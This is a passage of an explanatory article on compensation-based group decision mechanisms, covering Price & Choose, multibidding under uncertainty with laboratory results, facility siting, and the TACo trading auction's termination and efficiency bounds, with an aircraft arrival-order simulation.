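If agent 1 sets the prices in the running example, agent 2 pays 0.83 units for option 1 and receives 0.83 for option 2. Agent 2's cost is 6.67 under either option. It picks option 2, and agent 1's cost is 5.83. If agent 2 sets the prices instead, agent 1 receives 3.75 for option 1 and pays 3.75 for option 2. Agent 1 picks option 2 at a full cost of 8.75, and agent 2's cost is 3.75. Agent 1's payment for option 2 is therefore 0.83 or 3.75, the two ends of the range, depending on who sets the prices. Each agent's cost is 2.92 units lower when it moves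 first.

The agents can bid for the right to go first and set prices, with the winner paying its bid to the other. In equilibrium, the winning bid is 1.46, half the advantage of going first. If agent 1 wins, it pays 1.46 for that right and 0.83 for option 2. If agent 2 wins, it receives 3.75 for option 2 and pays 1.46 to agent 1. Either way, agent 1 pays agent 2 a net 2.29.

With more than two agents, each agent in turn sets prices for the next, and the last agent chooses an option. Each agent after the first then pays its predecessor the price of the chosen option. Every agent except the first gets its average, so the first agent's advantage grows with the group's total gain.

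If the second agent has a fallback, Echenique and Núñez drop the rule that prices sum to zero and let that agent opt out. The first agent then only has to offer the second an outcome as good as its fallback. If opting out led to option 1 without payment, agent 1 would pay 1.67 if it moved first, and agent 2 could charge 7.5 if it did. These amounts are the limits of the wider range of transfers that both agents prefer to option 1.

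Echenique and Núñez prove that the outcome is still efficient when an agent's value for money changes with the amount it has, as long as this value does not depend on which option wins.

Price & Choose depends on the first agent knowing the second one's costs. If agent 1 thinks 0.5 units will persuade agent 2, it sets prices of 0.5 and −0.5. Agent 2 then faces a cost of 6.33 for option 1 and 7 for option 2, so it chooses option 1. Agent 2 may also refuse a lopsided deal out of spite. Echenique and Núñez cite an experiment by Brown and Velez on a related way of dividing goods, in which second movers tended to be adversarial. Echenique and Núñez show that the efficiency result still holds under some behaviour of this kind, at least with two agents.

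### Bidding without knowing the others' costs

Agents often know only their own costs. Veszteg (2004), in *Multibidding Game under Uncertainty*, studied the multibidding mechanism in this case, with two options. Each agent knows how much it prefers one option to the other, but knows only the probabilities of the others' preferences. In the equilibria Veszteg looked for, all agents use the same rule to turn their preferences into bids. An agent's bids then depend only on the difference between its costs under the two options, and a bigger difference leads to a bigger bid.

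Agents with strong preferences usually bid less than the safe amount, which is half the difference. Bidding less makes them more likely to lose but reduces what they pay if they win. If all differences within a range centred on zero are equally likely, the best bid is a third of the difference. Suppose the agents in the running example believe this about each other's differences. Agent 1 has a difference of 7.5 and offers 2.5 units for option 2, while agent 2 has a difference of 1.67 and offers 0.56 for option 1. Option 2 wins, and agent 1 pays a net 1.53 units.

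With two agents, understating doesn't reduce efficiency if beliefs are symmetric, meaning that an agent is as likely to prefer the first option by a given amount as to prefer the second by that amount. Both agents then understate in the same way, so the one with more at stake still outbids the other. The result also holds without symmetric beliefs if the agents are rivals in mirror-image positions, such as two cities that each want to host a casino.

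If both agents are likely to prefer the same option, each has a reason to bid less for it and let the other pay, so that option can lose when it should win.

With three or more agents, the mechanism can fail even if beliefs are symmetric. The group adds up the bids on each side, so it chooses the right outcome every time only if everyone bids the same fraction of what they have at stake. In equilibrium, this fraction usually varies between agents. Suppose an agent with 9 units at stake bids a quarter of that, or 2.25, while two opponents with 4 units each bid 30%, or 1.2 each. The opponents win by 2.4 to 2.25, although they have only 8 units at stake between them.

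Very large groups are almost efficient. The sum of everyone else's bids is so spread out that raising a bid by one unit has about the same effect on the result whether the bid is small or large, so everyone bids roughly a quarter of their difference. In Veszteg's simulations with evenly spread preferences, the share of efficient choices was 98.6% with three agents, 99.1% with five and 99.6% with 20. But Veszteg also shows that inefficient choices can persist in very large groups if people expect most of the others to prefer the same option.

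### Laboratory tests

Pérez-Castrillo and Veszteg tested these predictions with 36 people, 20 in Castellón and 16 in Barcelona. Veszteg (2004) reports the experiment in the thesis *Auctions, Mechanisms and Uncertainty*. Each session had 20 paid rounds in pairs, then another 20 in larger groups, of ten people in Castellón and eight in Barcelona. A computer formed new groups every round and gave each person a value for each of two projects, with every whole number from 0 to 300 equally likely. Participants saw only their own values, knew how the computer drew them, and could not talk to each other.

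The groups chose the better project in about three quarters of cases. The table also shows the share of the maximum possible value they obtained, next to approximate figures for choosing by coin toss.

| | Decisions | Better project chosen | Share of possible value | Same share with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, pairs | 160 | 81% | 96% | about 82% |
| Barcelona, groups of eight | 40 | 70% | 95% | about 90% |
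| Castellón, pairs | 200 | 72% | 91% | about 82% |
| Castellón, groups of ten | 40 | 58% | 94% | about 91% |

A coin toss would also achieve a large share of the possible value, because the two projects often have similar totals, especially in large groups. The pairs clearly did better than chance, but the evidence that the groups of ten did is weak. With only 40 decisions, the 90% confidence interval for how often they chose the better project runs from 44% to 71%, which includes the 50% expected from a coin toss. In theory, the pairs should have been right every time and the larger groups about 99% of the time.

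People based their bids on the difference between their two values, as the theory predicts, but they didn't all bid the same fraction of it. Depending on the treatment, between 50% and 63% bid in line with the equilibrium. Some people in Castellón made the safe bid of half the difference, while many in Barcelona bid less than the equilibrium amount. Between 13% and 30% bid in ways the researchers could not explain.

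Variation of this kind can do more damage than cautious bidding. If one person bids a fifth of a difference of 7.5 and another bids half of a difference of 4, the second wins by 2 to 1.5, and the group gets the wrong project. This probably helps explain why the pairs in Barcelona did best. They bid only 22% of the difference on average, well below the predicted third, but their bidding varied less. The cautious bidders in these pairs also had little reason to change, because switching to the equilibrium strategy would have earned them only about 1% more against the bids that others actually made. Efficiency did not clearly improve over twenty rounds of practice.

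### Siting an unwanted facility

A waste site, a prison or an airport can benefit a whole region, but the people who live nearby bear most of the burden. Economists have long proposed auctions to choose the location. In O'Sullivan's 1993 version, which Veszteg describes, the city with the lowest bid hosts the facility and receives the highest bid as compensation. An earlier low-bid auction by Kunreuther and Kleindorfer selects an efficient site if the bidders bid cautiously, but only when the communities that don't host the facility don't care where it goes.

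Multibidding does not need that condition, because each town bids on every site, including those in other towns. Suppose three towns have to choose a site for a waste plant. Hosting it would cost town A 30 units, town B 18 and town C 24. Town A lies downwind of town B, so a plant in B would also cost A 9 units. There are no other spillovers. The total costs are 30 for a site in A, 27 for B and 24 for C. These are the towns' safe bids:

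| | Site in A | Site in B | Site in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | −17 | 4 | 13 |
| Town B | 6 | −12 | 6 |
| Town C | 8 | 8 | −16 |
| Total | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The plant goes to town C, although an auction that compared only hosting costs would have put it in town B. Each town gets back one of the 3 leftover units, so A pays 12, B pays 5, and C receives 17. Their full costs are 12, 5 and 7, each one unit below the town's average cost over the three sites.

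The same approach works for facilities that towns or countries want. *In whose backyard* (Pérez Castrillo and Wettstein, 2006) gives a major sports event as an example alongside a nuclear reactor. Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou suggest using the smooth version for large European research facilities. A 2006 European report listed 35 such projects but did not specify how the countries should choose the locations.

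Multibidding gives the towns little control over how they divide the cost. *Choosing and sharing* (2011) offers a different mechanism for cases such as nuclear waste, where every community benefits but only the host bears major costs. The mechanism selects the community with the lowest hosting cost and allows any division of that cost that leaves no community worse off than if it had stayed out.

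Veszteg assumes that the plant will affect every town, whether or not the town bids. A town that stays out is therefore in the same position as one that bids zero, except that it also gives up its share of the leftover money, so it has no reason to abstain. But a town that can block the plant may prefer to do so. In the example, Town B pays 5 units, so it would rather have no plant if it values the plant at less than that.

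## The trading auction for consensus, step by step

In multibidding, an agent must choose all its bids at once, and it needs to know the others' costs to find an equilibrium. The trading auction for consensus (TACo), by Im and colleagues, breaks the bidding into many small offers. Agents take turns selecting an option. With each selection, an agent promises every other agent a small payment if that option wins, and nobody pays anything until the auction ends.

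### One turn

Everyone keeps two running tables, each with a row for every agent and a column for every option. The entry $O_{ij}$ in the offer table is the number of asset units agent $i$ will receive if option $j$ wins. The entry $P_{ij}$ in the pay table is the number it will owe. Both tables start at zero. Each agent also has a private row of costs, $C_{ij}$, and its private asset valuation, $b_i$. From these it works out its profit under each option:

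$$J_{ij} = b_i\,(O_{ij} - P_{ij}) - C_{ij} .$$

An agent's profit is its full cost with the sign reversed, so the option with the highest profit has the lowest full cost.

On its turn, an agent selects its most profitable option and broadcasts the selection. With $n$ agents and a trading unit of $d$, everyone then adds $nd$ to the selecting agent's entry for that option in the pay table and $d$ to every agent's entry for it in the offer table. The selecting agent is also offered $d$, so it promises a net $(n-1)d$, and each of the others gains $d$. With four aircraft and a trading unit of two credits, an aircraft that selects an arrival order promises six credits, two to each of the others.

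The promises under each option therefore always balance. Over a full round of turns, each agent promises $(n-1)d$ once and gains $d$ from each of the other $n-1$ agents, so its positions across all the options also sum to zero. Multibidding requires the agents' bids to meet this condition, but in TACo the condition follows from taking turns.

### The two agents reach agreement

Im and colleagues work through the two-agent example with a trading unit of 1 and agent 1 going first. The table shows each agent's cost for each option just before each step, in that agent's own cost units and including promised payments.

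| Step | Agent 1: option 1 | Agent 1: option 2 | Agent 2: option 1 | Agent 2: option 2 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 | Agent 1 selects option 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.8 | 7 | 7.8 | Agent 2 selects option 1 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 7.8 | Agent 1 selects option 2 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.6 | Agent 2 selects option 2 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 7.8 | Agent 1 selects option 2 |

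Agent 1 first selects option 2 and promises agent 2 one unit if that option wins. This lowers agent 2's cost for option 2 from 9 to 7.8, but option 1 still costs it only 7, so it selects option 1 and promises agent 1 one unit if option 1 wins. Agent 1 selects option 2 again, which doubles its promise. In step 4, agent 2 selects option 2 because its cost is now 6.6, compared with 8.2 for option 1. Every selection promises the other agent a unit, so this one reduces agent 1's net promise from two units to one.

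At step 5, agent 1 faces the same figures as at step 3. It would select option 2 again, agent 2 would do the same, and they would repeat these two steps forever. Since both agents select option 2 every time, the auction ends. If $j^*$ is the winning option, each agent makes a single payment of

$$\pi_i = P_{ij^*} - O_{ij^*},$$

or receives that amount if it is negative. Here agent 1 pays agent 2 one unit, and their full costs are 4.8 and 7.8. Agent 2's promise to pay for option 1 lapses.

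Agent 2 accepts option 2 for one unit, although it would need 1.67 to prefer option 2 to option 1 without payment. It does so because option 1 without payment is no longer available. Agent 2 promised to pay for option 1 when it selected it in step 2, which raised the cost of that option from 7 to 8.2.

Agent 1's promises lower agent 2's cost for option 2, and agent 2's own promises raise its cost for option 1. Agent 2 accepts option 2 once these two changes together cover its gap of 1.67 units, but it receives only what agent 1 promised. Because both agents' promises grow at the same pace, agent 2 receives roughly half the gap if the trading unit is small. This is 0.83 units, the lowest transfer that multibidding allows.

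Agent 2 ends up slightly better off than with a coin toss, where its expected cost would be 8, but worse off than if the group had chosen option 1.

### The size of the unit and the order of turns

A trading unit of 1 is coarse for an agent whose whole gap is 1.67, so the result depends on who starts. Suppose agent 2 goes first and selects option 1. Agent 1 then selects option 2, which leaves agent 2 facing costs of 8.2 and 7.8, so agent 2 switches to option 2. This switch cancels the only unit that agent 1 had promised and returns agent 1 to the position it was in on its first turn. The auction ends with no payment and costs of 4 and 9. Agent 2 would then prefer option 1, even though it would have to pay a unit for it.

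With a trading unit of 0.1, agent 1 pays 0.8 units whoever goes first. This precision makes the auction longer, with 18 or 19 selections before the positions repeat instead of three or four.

Im and colleagues advise choosing a trading unit in proportion to the agents' costs, because steps that are too large can hide the differences between the options. This is hard to do when the costs are private, because whoever sets the unit needs at least a rough idea of what the agents have at stake.

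### When the agents go round in circles

The entries in the offer and pay tables never fall, so neither table can return to an earlier state, but the difference between them can, because promises in opposite directions cancel out. If the same difference recurs with the same agent about to move, that agent and every agent after it will make the same selections as before, so the agents are in a cycle. Each agent can detect the cycle on its own by recording past positions.

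The cycle in the two-agent example contained only one option, but a cycle can contain several. Suppose three agents choose between two options with a trading unit of 1. Agents 1 and 3 would each save 1.4 asset units under option 2, while agent 2 would save 1.8 units under option 1. The table shows how much the agent taking each turn prefers its selection after accounting for the promises.

| Step | Agent | Selection | Advantage over the other option |
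|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Option 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | Option 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | Option 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | Option 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2 | Option 2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3 | Option 1 | 0.6 |

All three agents switch sides in the second round, and after six steps their promises have cancelled out. They can't settle because the trading unit is too large. With three agents, each selection costs the selecting agent a net two units, more than any of them has at stake.

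When the agents detect a cycle, they multiply the trading unit by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They keep their existing promises, clear the record of past positions, and continue with the smaller unit. In this example, halving the unit once brings all three agents to option 2. Im and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.9$ in most of their tests.

At each cycle, the agents check whether every agent is nearly indifferent between the options in the cycle, meaning that its profits under them differ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If so, the auction ends, and the group takes the option that appears most often among the agents' latest selections. A cycle with only one option passes automatically. Im and colleagues prove that repeated reductions always end the auction.

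The same $\varepsilon$ can be a looser tolerance for one agent than for another, because the formula measures each agent's profit in that agent's own cost units. If one airline counts its costs in euros and another in thousands of euros, a tolerance of 1 is a thousand times looser for the second airline. An agent with a loose tolerance may count as indifferent even when it still has a lot to gain or lose.

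### Choosing without looking ahead

Im and colleagues call their auction procedurally rational, meaning that the selection the rules prescribe at each step is also the one in the agent's own interest. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term for a concept he found in psychology. He contrasted it with substantive rationality, behaviour that suits the agent's goals under the circumstances, however the agent arrives at it.

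At each step in TACo, the agent picks the option that would be best for itself if the auction ended with the promises made so far. It does not consider how its selection will affect what the others select later, or what it will have paid by the end. When agent 2 went first with a trading unit of 1, it made the best selection by this standard every time but still finished with a cost of 9, the highest it could have had without any auction.

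Ferraioli and Penna (2012) point out in *Imperfect best-response mechanisms* that always choosing the best reply to the current situation is myopic. But *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011), by Nisan, Schapira and colleagues, identifies a class of games in which this myopia does no harm, because an agent can do no better than to keep making its best reply as long as everyone else does too. This class includes models of internet routing.

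The class consists of games in which players can rule out actions that are never a best reply, one after another, until only one combination of actions remains. That combination must also be the best one for each player among those still possible when that player first has to rule out an action. According to Ferraioli and Penna, the guarantee does not hold for games in general.

The theorem does not cover TACo as it stands, because it applies to a fixed game played repeatedly, while every selection in TACo changes the payoffs. The second condition also looks hard to meet when the agents want different outcomes. So procedural rationality gives an agent a reason to make each selection if it considers only the current promises, but an agent that looks ahead may have reason to select something else.

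### What the agents have to settle first

TACo is decentralized in that no auctioneer runs the trading, but it relies on several arrangements that someone has to make beforehand.

The agents need a common list of options, and the auction cannot improve a bad list. Im and colleagues acknowledge in their later work on air traffic that some or all of the options may be poor. The agents also need a fixed order of turns, a starting value for $d$, and values for $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. An authority can set these parameters, or the agents can agree on them. They are public and contain no private information, but the running example shows that the order and the starting value of $d$ can affect who pays how much, so agents who know this may disagree about them too. The group also needs a rule for ties, because an agent that broke the same tie differently each time would not repeat its earlier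 selections in a cycle.

Every agent must receive every broadcast. If an agent misses a selection, its tables will differ from everyone else's, and it will respond to promises the others don't recognize.

Finally, someone has to enforce the payments, which are due only after the choice is made. The rules also don't limit what an agent can promise, so it may owe more credits than it has. A third party could hold deposits or penalize agents who default, but the group would then depend on an outside authority to give the promises their value.

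### What the selections reveal

The agents never announce their costs or asset valuations. Im and colleagues therefore describe the auction as privacy-preserving, and say that the agents need to broadcast only their selections. These selections are enough for everyone to update the offer and pay tables. To end a cycle that contains several options, each agent must also tell the others, yes or no, whether its profits are within the tolerance, because only that agent can check this.

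Each selection shows anyone listening that the agent prefers that option under the current promises. In the running example, agent 2 still selected option 1 when it would have received one unit under option 2, so it must value option 1 at least one unit more than option 2. It switched to option 2 when it would have received two units under option 2 and paid one under option 1, so the gap is at most three units. Listeners learn less about agent 1, only that its gap is at least two units, when it is actually 7.5.

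A smaller trading unit makes the payment more precise because it measures agent 2's preferences more precisely. If the unit is 0.1 and agent 1 goes first, agent 2's selections show that its gap is between 1.5 and 1.7 units, close to the true figure of 1.67.

Agent 2's selections reveal the gap in asset units, but not its costs or its asset valuation separately. If the costs and the valuation were all twice as high, agent 2 would make the same selections.

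This protection disappears if the others know the agent's costs from elsewhere. Suppose they know that option 2 costs agent 2 two of its own cost units more than option 1. A gap of 1.5 to 1.7 asset units then puts its valuation between 1.18 and 1.33, close to the true value of 1.2. In their later air traffic system, Im and colleagues treat the asset valuations as private but assume that participants share some operational costs or that a regulator can compute them. They warn that the regulator's signals could reveal the valuations over several rounds of negotiation. The selections within a single auction can also narrow them down.

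*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) proposes a fair test of whether an auction reveals more than it needs to. With everyone else's preferences fixed, the process should distinguish between two sets of preferences an agent might have only if they lead to different outcomes. Much of what agent 2 reveals in the running example is necessary in this sense. Any gap between one and three units leads to the same selections and the same payment, while a gap of four would have led agent 1 to pay two units.

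TACo fails the test when there is a third option. Suppose options 1 and 3 cost agent 1 the same, and consider two cases: agent 2's favourite is option 1 in the first and option 3 in the second. In both cases, the favourite has the same advantage over option 2, and the remaining option has a very high cost for agent 2. The auction ends with option 2 and a payment of one unit in both cases, but everyone can tell from agent 2's first selection which option it wanted most.

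This standard is demanding, and some well-known auctions also fail it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Haupt and Hitzig show that an auctioneer who asks one bidder at a time yes-or-no questions cannot run such an auction without learning more than necessary. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) gives a similar result for the losing bidders alone, when there are at least three bidders. A first-price auction meets the standard if the price falls until someone accepts it.

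But those bidders reveal their information to an auctioneer, while agents in TACo reveal theirs to each other. Haupt and Hitzig cite a lawsuit in which Texas and other plaintiffs alleged that Google used advertisers' past bids to set each one's minimum price in later auctions. Airlines whose aircraft meet at the same waypoints every day could make similar use of what they learn about one another.

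## Whether the trading auction stops, and how good its choice is

Im and colleagues prove that TACo always ends. They do not prove that the result is efficient, but an approximate guarantee follows from the auction's rules.

### Why the auction has to end

An agent's own selection lowers the sum of its profits over all the options by $(n-1)d\,b_i$ in its own cost units. The payments it promises and the payments others promise it balance over a full round, so the sum returns to its earlier value after $n$ turns. In the running example, agent 2's costs under the two options, including promised payments, add up to 16, 14.8, 16, 14.8 and 16 over the five steps.

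No single profit can fall very far either. An agent selects only its most profitable option, whose profit is at least the agent's average, and the selection lowers that profit by $(n-1)d\,b_i$. The agent's own selections therefore can't push a profit more than that far below the average, and other agents' selections only raise its profits. A very costly option may start lower, but the agent has no reason to select it. Since each profit is bounded below and the sum stays within a fixed range, each profit is also bounded above.

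As long as the trading unit stays the same, an agent's profits change in steps of $d\,b_i$, so they can take only finitely many values between a floor and a ceiling. The auction must therefore eventually repeat a combination of profits with the same agent about to move, which means that the agents are in a cycle.

The promises that the agents make during a cycle have to cancel out. Suppose agent $i$ selects option $j$ a total of $\Delta_{ij}$ times in one cycle. Its position can return to where it started only if its entries for that option in the pay and offer tables have grown by the same amount:

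$$nd\,\Delta_{ij} = d\sum_k \Delta_{kj} .$$

Dividing by $nd$ shows that each agent $i$ selects option $j$ exactly as often as the average agent does, so all agents select it equally often. For example, the three agents who cycled with a trading unit of 1 each selected option 1 once and option 2 once in six steps.

An agent in a cycle therefore selects every option in it at least once, and each of those options must be at least as profitable as the average of the cycle's options when the agent selects it. This keeps the profits close together. None can be more than $(n-1)d\,b_i$ below the average. If the cycle contains $p$ options and all but one of them are at this floor, the remaining one is $p$ times that amount above them. The sum itself also moves by $(n-1)d\,b_i$ during a round, so the largest possible gap is $(p+1)(n-1)d\,b_i$. Im and colleagues replace $p$ with the number of all options,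 $m$, and $b_i$ with the highest asset valuation of any agent, $b_{\max}$, to get one limit for everybody:

$$(m+1)\,d\,(n-1)\,b_{\max} .$$

The limit is proportional to $d$, so after enough cuts to the trading unit, every agent's gap is smaller than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The auction then ends, unless a cycle with only one option has already ended it.

### How long it can take

Im and colleagues also calculate the largest number of steps that the agents can spend in cycles:

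$$\left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\varepsilon}{(m+1)\,d_0\,(n-1)\,b_{\max}} \right\rceil \cdot n\,\big((m+1)(n-1)\big)^{nm},$$

where $d_0$ is the starting value of the trading unit. The logarithm is the number of cuts that bring the gaps below the tolerance. The rest is the greatest possible length of one cycle. Within a cycle, each of the $nm$ profits can take at most $(m+1)(n-1)$ values, and any of the $n$ agents may be the one to move.

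For four agents and 24 options, the limit is about $4\times10^{180}$ steps per cycle. In Im and colleagues' simulations of that size, the median auction took 53 steps, or about 13 turns for each agent. With five aircraft and all 120 arrival orders, the limit for one cycle has more than 1,600 digits.

The formula is so far from practice because it counts every combination of values as if the auction might pass through all of them. But the profits are tied together, because promises balance under each option and across each agent's options. Even in the running example, the formula allows 162 steps per cycle, but the actual cycle has two.

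However, the formula leaves out the steps before the first cycle, so it can understate how long the auction takes. The number of these steps depends on the size of the disagreement. In the running example, agent 2 gives way after roughly $1.67/d$ selections, which is 17 with a trading unit of 0.1 and about 1,670 with a unit of 0.001. The formula doesn't include the agents' costs, so it can't serve as a time limit for the whole auction. It also contains $b_{\max}$, which is private information, so calculating the limit beforehand would require at least a rough ceiling on the agents' asset valuations. Im and colleagues list tighter bounds and better scalability as future work.

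The choice of $\gamma$ also affects the number of steps. Reducing the trading unit to less than a tenth of its starting value takes 22 cuts with $\gamma = 0.9$ and four with $\gamma = 0.5$. In the three-agent example, agents using $\gamma = 0.9$ repeat the same six-step cycle without agreeing at units of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, then agree on option 2 at a unit of 0.66. This takes 30 steps, compared with 12 when $\gamma = 0.5$. Agents 1 and 3 also each pay more with $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.66 instead of 0.5.

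A very small $\gamma$ isn't necessarily faster, because agents who still disagree after a large cut must close the remaining gap in tiny steps. A looser tolerance saves time more predictably, since raising $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/\gamma$ removes one cycle from the worst case.

### How far the choice can be from the best one

None of this shows whether the agents settle on a good option. In a 2026 overview, Im claims that TACo ends in finite time, keeps valuations private and is incentive compatible, but does not claim that it is efficient. In their later air traffic study, Im and colleagues write that there is "no formal guarantee" that TACo's total cost will be lower than with voting.

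Still, the auction's rules imply a limit on the loss if every agent always makes the prescribed selection. The derivation is short, although Im and colleagues don't give it.

Suppose the auction ends in a cycle with a single option, $w$. Number the agents in the order in which they move in the last round. As before, $c_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s cost under option $j$ in asset units. Let $x_{ij}$ be the net number of units that agent $i$ stands to receive under option $j$ at the start of that round. By the time agent $i$ moves, $i-1$ other agents have selected $w$, and each has promised it another $d$ units. Agent $i$ then selects $w$ too, so for every option $j$,

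$$c_{iw} - x_{iw} - (i-1)d \;\le\; c_{ij} - x_{ij} .$$

Now add up these inequalities over all the agents. The promises under each option sum to zero, so every $x$ drops out. The extra units add up to $0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1)$ times $d$, which leaves

$$\sum_i c_{iw} \;\le\; \sum_i c_{ij} + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d .$$

The winning option therefore costs the group at most $n(n-1)/2$ trading units more than the best one. This limit is one unit with two agents, six with four and 45 with ten. It uses the trading unit $d$ from the last cycle, after any cuts.

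In the running example, the limit is one asset unit when the trading unit $d$ is 1, and the totals of the two options differ by 5.83 units. Option 2 therefore has to win, whoever goes first, as it would with any trading unit below 5.83. In the three-agent example, option 2's total is only one unit higher, which is less than the limit of 1.5 for a trading unit of 0.5. The agents chose option 2, but only a trading unit below a third would have made this certain.

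The reasoning is almost the same as for multibidding, but in TACo the agents find an approximately efficient option without knowing each other's costs. A smaller trading unit makes the approximation closer but the auction longer. With two agents, a unit ten times smaller reduces the largest possible loss tenfold and makes the auction about ten times longer. With more agents, the unit also has to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square of their number to keep the same limit on the total loss.

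The limit is looser if the auction ends while several options are still in the cycle. An agent's latest selection may have become $(n-1)d$ units less attractive since the agent made it, and the winning option may be worse than that selection by the tolerance, which is $\varepsilon/b_i$ in asset units. Adding this up over the agents gives a largest possible loss of

$$n(n-1)\,d + \varepsilon\sum_i \frac{1}{b_i} .$$

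A smaller trading unit doesn't reduce the second term. In the running example, a tolerance of 1 would contribute 2.08 units. An agent with a very low asset valuation could contribute far more.

### When the order of turns decides the outcome

If the difference in value to the group between two options is smaller than the limit, either may win, and the order of turns can decide which. Suppose agent 1 would save 0.2 asset units under option 2, and agent 2 would save 0.9 under option 1. Option 1 is better for the group by 0.7 units.

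With a trading unit of 1, agent 1 goes first and selects its favourite, option 2. This promises agent 2 one unit, more than the 0.9 it would lose, so agent 2 also selects option 2. Its selection cancels agent 1's promise, the positions repeat, and option 2 wins without any payment, although it is the worse option. If agent 2 goes first, its favourite, option 1, likewise wins without any payment.

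A trading unit of 0.5 removes this advantage. Agent 1 again opens with option 2, but half a unit is not enough for agent 2, which selects option 1. Agent 1 then prefers to accept the half unit agent 2 has promised, and option 1 wins.

Im and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome generally depends on the order, and say that payments can reduce the differences in what agents receive. For repeated auctions, they suggest choosing the first agent at random or taking turns at starting. Either method would spread the advantage fairly but would not improve the choices. In the example with a unit of 1, the group would still get the worse option half the time.

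### What each agent can count on

The rules also imply a limit on what a single agent can lose, though Im and colleagues do not state this result either.

Suppose the trading unit has not changed during the auction. An agent's promised payments and receipts all start at zero. Any agents ahead of it in the order then promise it something, so on its first turn, its promised receipts minus its promised payments, summed over all the options, cannot be negative. The sum returns to the same value on each of its later turns. On the agent's turn, its average cost over the options, including the promises, is therefore no higher than its average cost without them, $\bar c_i$. The agent selects the option with the lowest cost, including the promises, so the winning option costs it no more than $\bar c_i$ at the moment it selects it.

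Its own selection then adds $(n-1)d$ to that cost, and the others' selections gradually bring it down again. Wherever in the round the auction stops, the agent's full cost is at most

$$\bar c_i + (n-1)\,d .$$

So TACo leaves each agent about as well off as a random option without payments would, or better. A safe bid in the multibidding mechanism gives the same protection without the extra $(n-1)d$ term.

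In the running example, the averages are 8.75 asset units for agent 1 and 6.67 for agent 2. The table shows each agent's full costs in asset units.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the two options | 8.75 | 6.67 |
| Trading unit 1, agent 1 first | 6 | 6.5 |
| Trading unit 1, agent 2 first | 5 | 7.5 |
| Trading unit 0.1, either first | 5.8 | 6.7 |

When agent 2 goes first with a unit of 1, it ends up 0.83 above its average, which is most of the one unit that the limit allows. With a unit of 0.1, it ends up only 0.03 above.

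The limit needs a small correction if the agents cut the trading unit in the middle of a round. An agent that has just made a promise at the old unit gets promises at the new, smaller one in return, so its sum does not fully recover. These shortfalls total at most $(n-1)(d_0-d)$ over the whole auction, spread over all $m$ options. With four aircraft and 24 orders, the correction is at most an eighth of the starting unit.

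The average can also leave out any option that nobody ever selected, since it has no promises under it. Adding terrible options to the list therefore doesn't weaken an agent's protection, unless another agent likes one enough to select it.

This reasoning relies only on the agent's own selections, so the limit holds even if the others select options strategically, provided that everyone settles on the same option. But an agent whose fallback is better than its average can still lose by taking part. In all three auctions in the table, agent 2 does worse than the 5.83 it would bear under option 1 without payment.

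### Whose costs weigh most

The efficiency limit applies to total cost in asset units, and the option that minimises this total may not minimise the plain sum of costs. Suppose a unit of the asset is worth 2 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2, and their costs are as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, own cost units | 4 | 6 |
| Agent 2, own cost units | 6 | 5 |
| Plain total | 10 | 11 |
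| Agent 1, asset units | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2, asset units | 12 | 10 |
| Total, asset units | 14 | 13 |

Option 1 has the lower total cost before payments, but option 2 wins if the trading unit is small. Agent 2 saves two asset units under option 2, while agent 1 loses only one, so agent 2 can keep promising payments after agent 1 stops. Agent 2 pays about half an asset unit. Agent 1's full cost is then about 5 in its own units, which equals its average over the two options. Agent 2's is about 5.25, slightly below its average of 5.5.

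If the agents measure their costs in different units, the plain total has no meaning, so a higher total is not a problem. But if both measure costs in minutes of delay, the group accepts an extra minute of total delay because agent 2 values credits less than agent 1 does. Dividing each agent's costs by its asset valuation doubles agent 2's costs and halves agent 1's, so a minute of agent 2's delay counts four times as much as a minute of agent 1's.

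In their later study, Im and colleagues assume that an agent's asset valuation is inversely proportional to the credits it holds, so its costs are weighted in proportion to those credits.

The group's loss from this is limited. If all costs are positive and the trading unit is very small, the winning option's plain total is at most $b_{\max}/b_{\min}$ times the lowest plain total, where $b_{\min}$ is the lowest asset valuation. In the example, the limit is a factor of 4, and the winning option's plain total is 10% above the lowest. When everyone values the asset equally, the two measures agree.

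### The waypoint experiment

Im and colleagues tested the auction in 1,000 simulated trials with four aircraft approaching a waypoint. If an aircraft shifts its arrival by $x_i$, its delay cost is $k_i x_i^2$, where $k_i$ is its urgency. Doubling the shift therefore quadruples the delay cost. The trials varied the aircraft's urgency, original arrival times and asset valuations.

The coordinator needs to know the urgency factors to work out the lowest-cost safe shifts for each of the 24 orders, so these factors are not really private in this test. The coordinator could already pick the order with the lowest total delay cost, but it could not take into account how much each aircraft values emission credits.

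Four other methods chose from the same orders. One was a vote, and another, the "random dictator", let one aircraft drawn by lot choose for everyone. A utilitarian coordinator imposed the order with the lowest total cost, and an egalitarian coordinator imposed the fairest order.

The optimality gap is the percentage by which a method's total cost exceeds the utilitarian coordinator's. TACo's median gap was 0%, and the largest in any trial was 20.3%. For fairness, Im and colleagues used the Gini index, which compares every agent's cost with every other's:

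$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}|c_i - c_j|}{2n\sum_i c_i} .$$

Here, $c_i$ is the cost counted for agent $i$. The index is 0 if all agents bear the same cost and 0.75 if one of four aircraft bears the entire cost. TACo's median index was 0.181. Im and colleagues report that TACo had the smallest median on both measures, although on the optimality gap it could at best tie with the utilitarian coordinator, whose gap is zero by definition.

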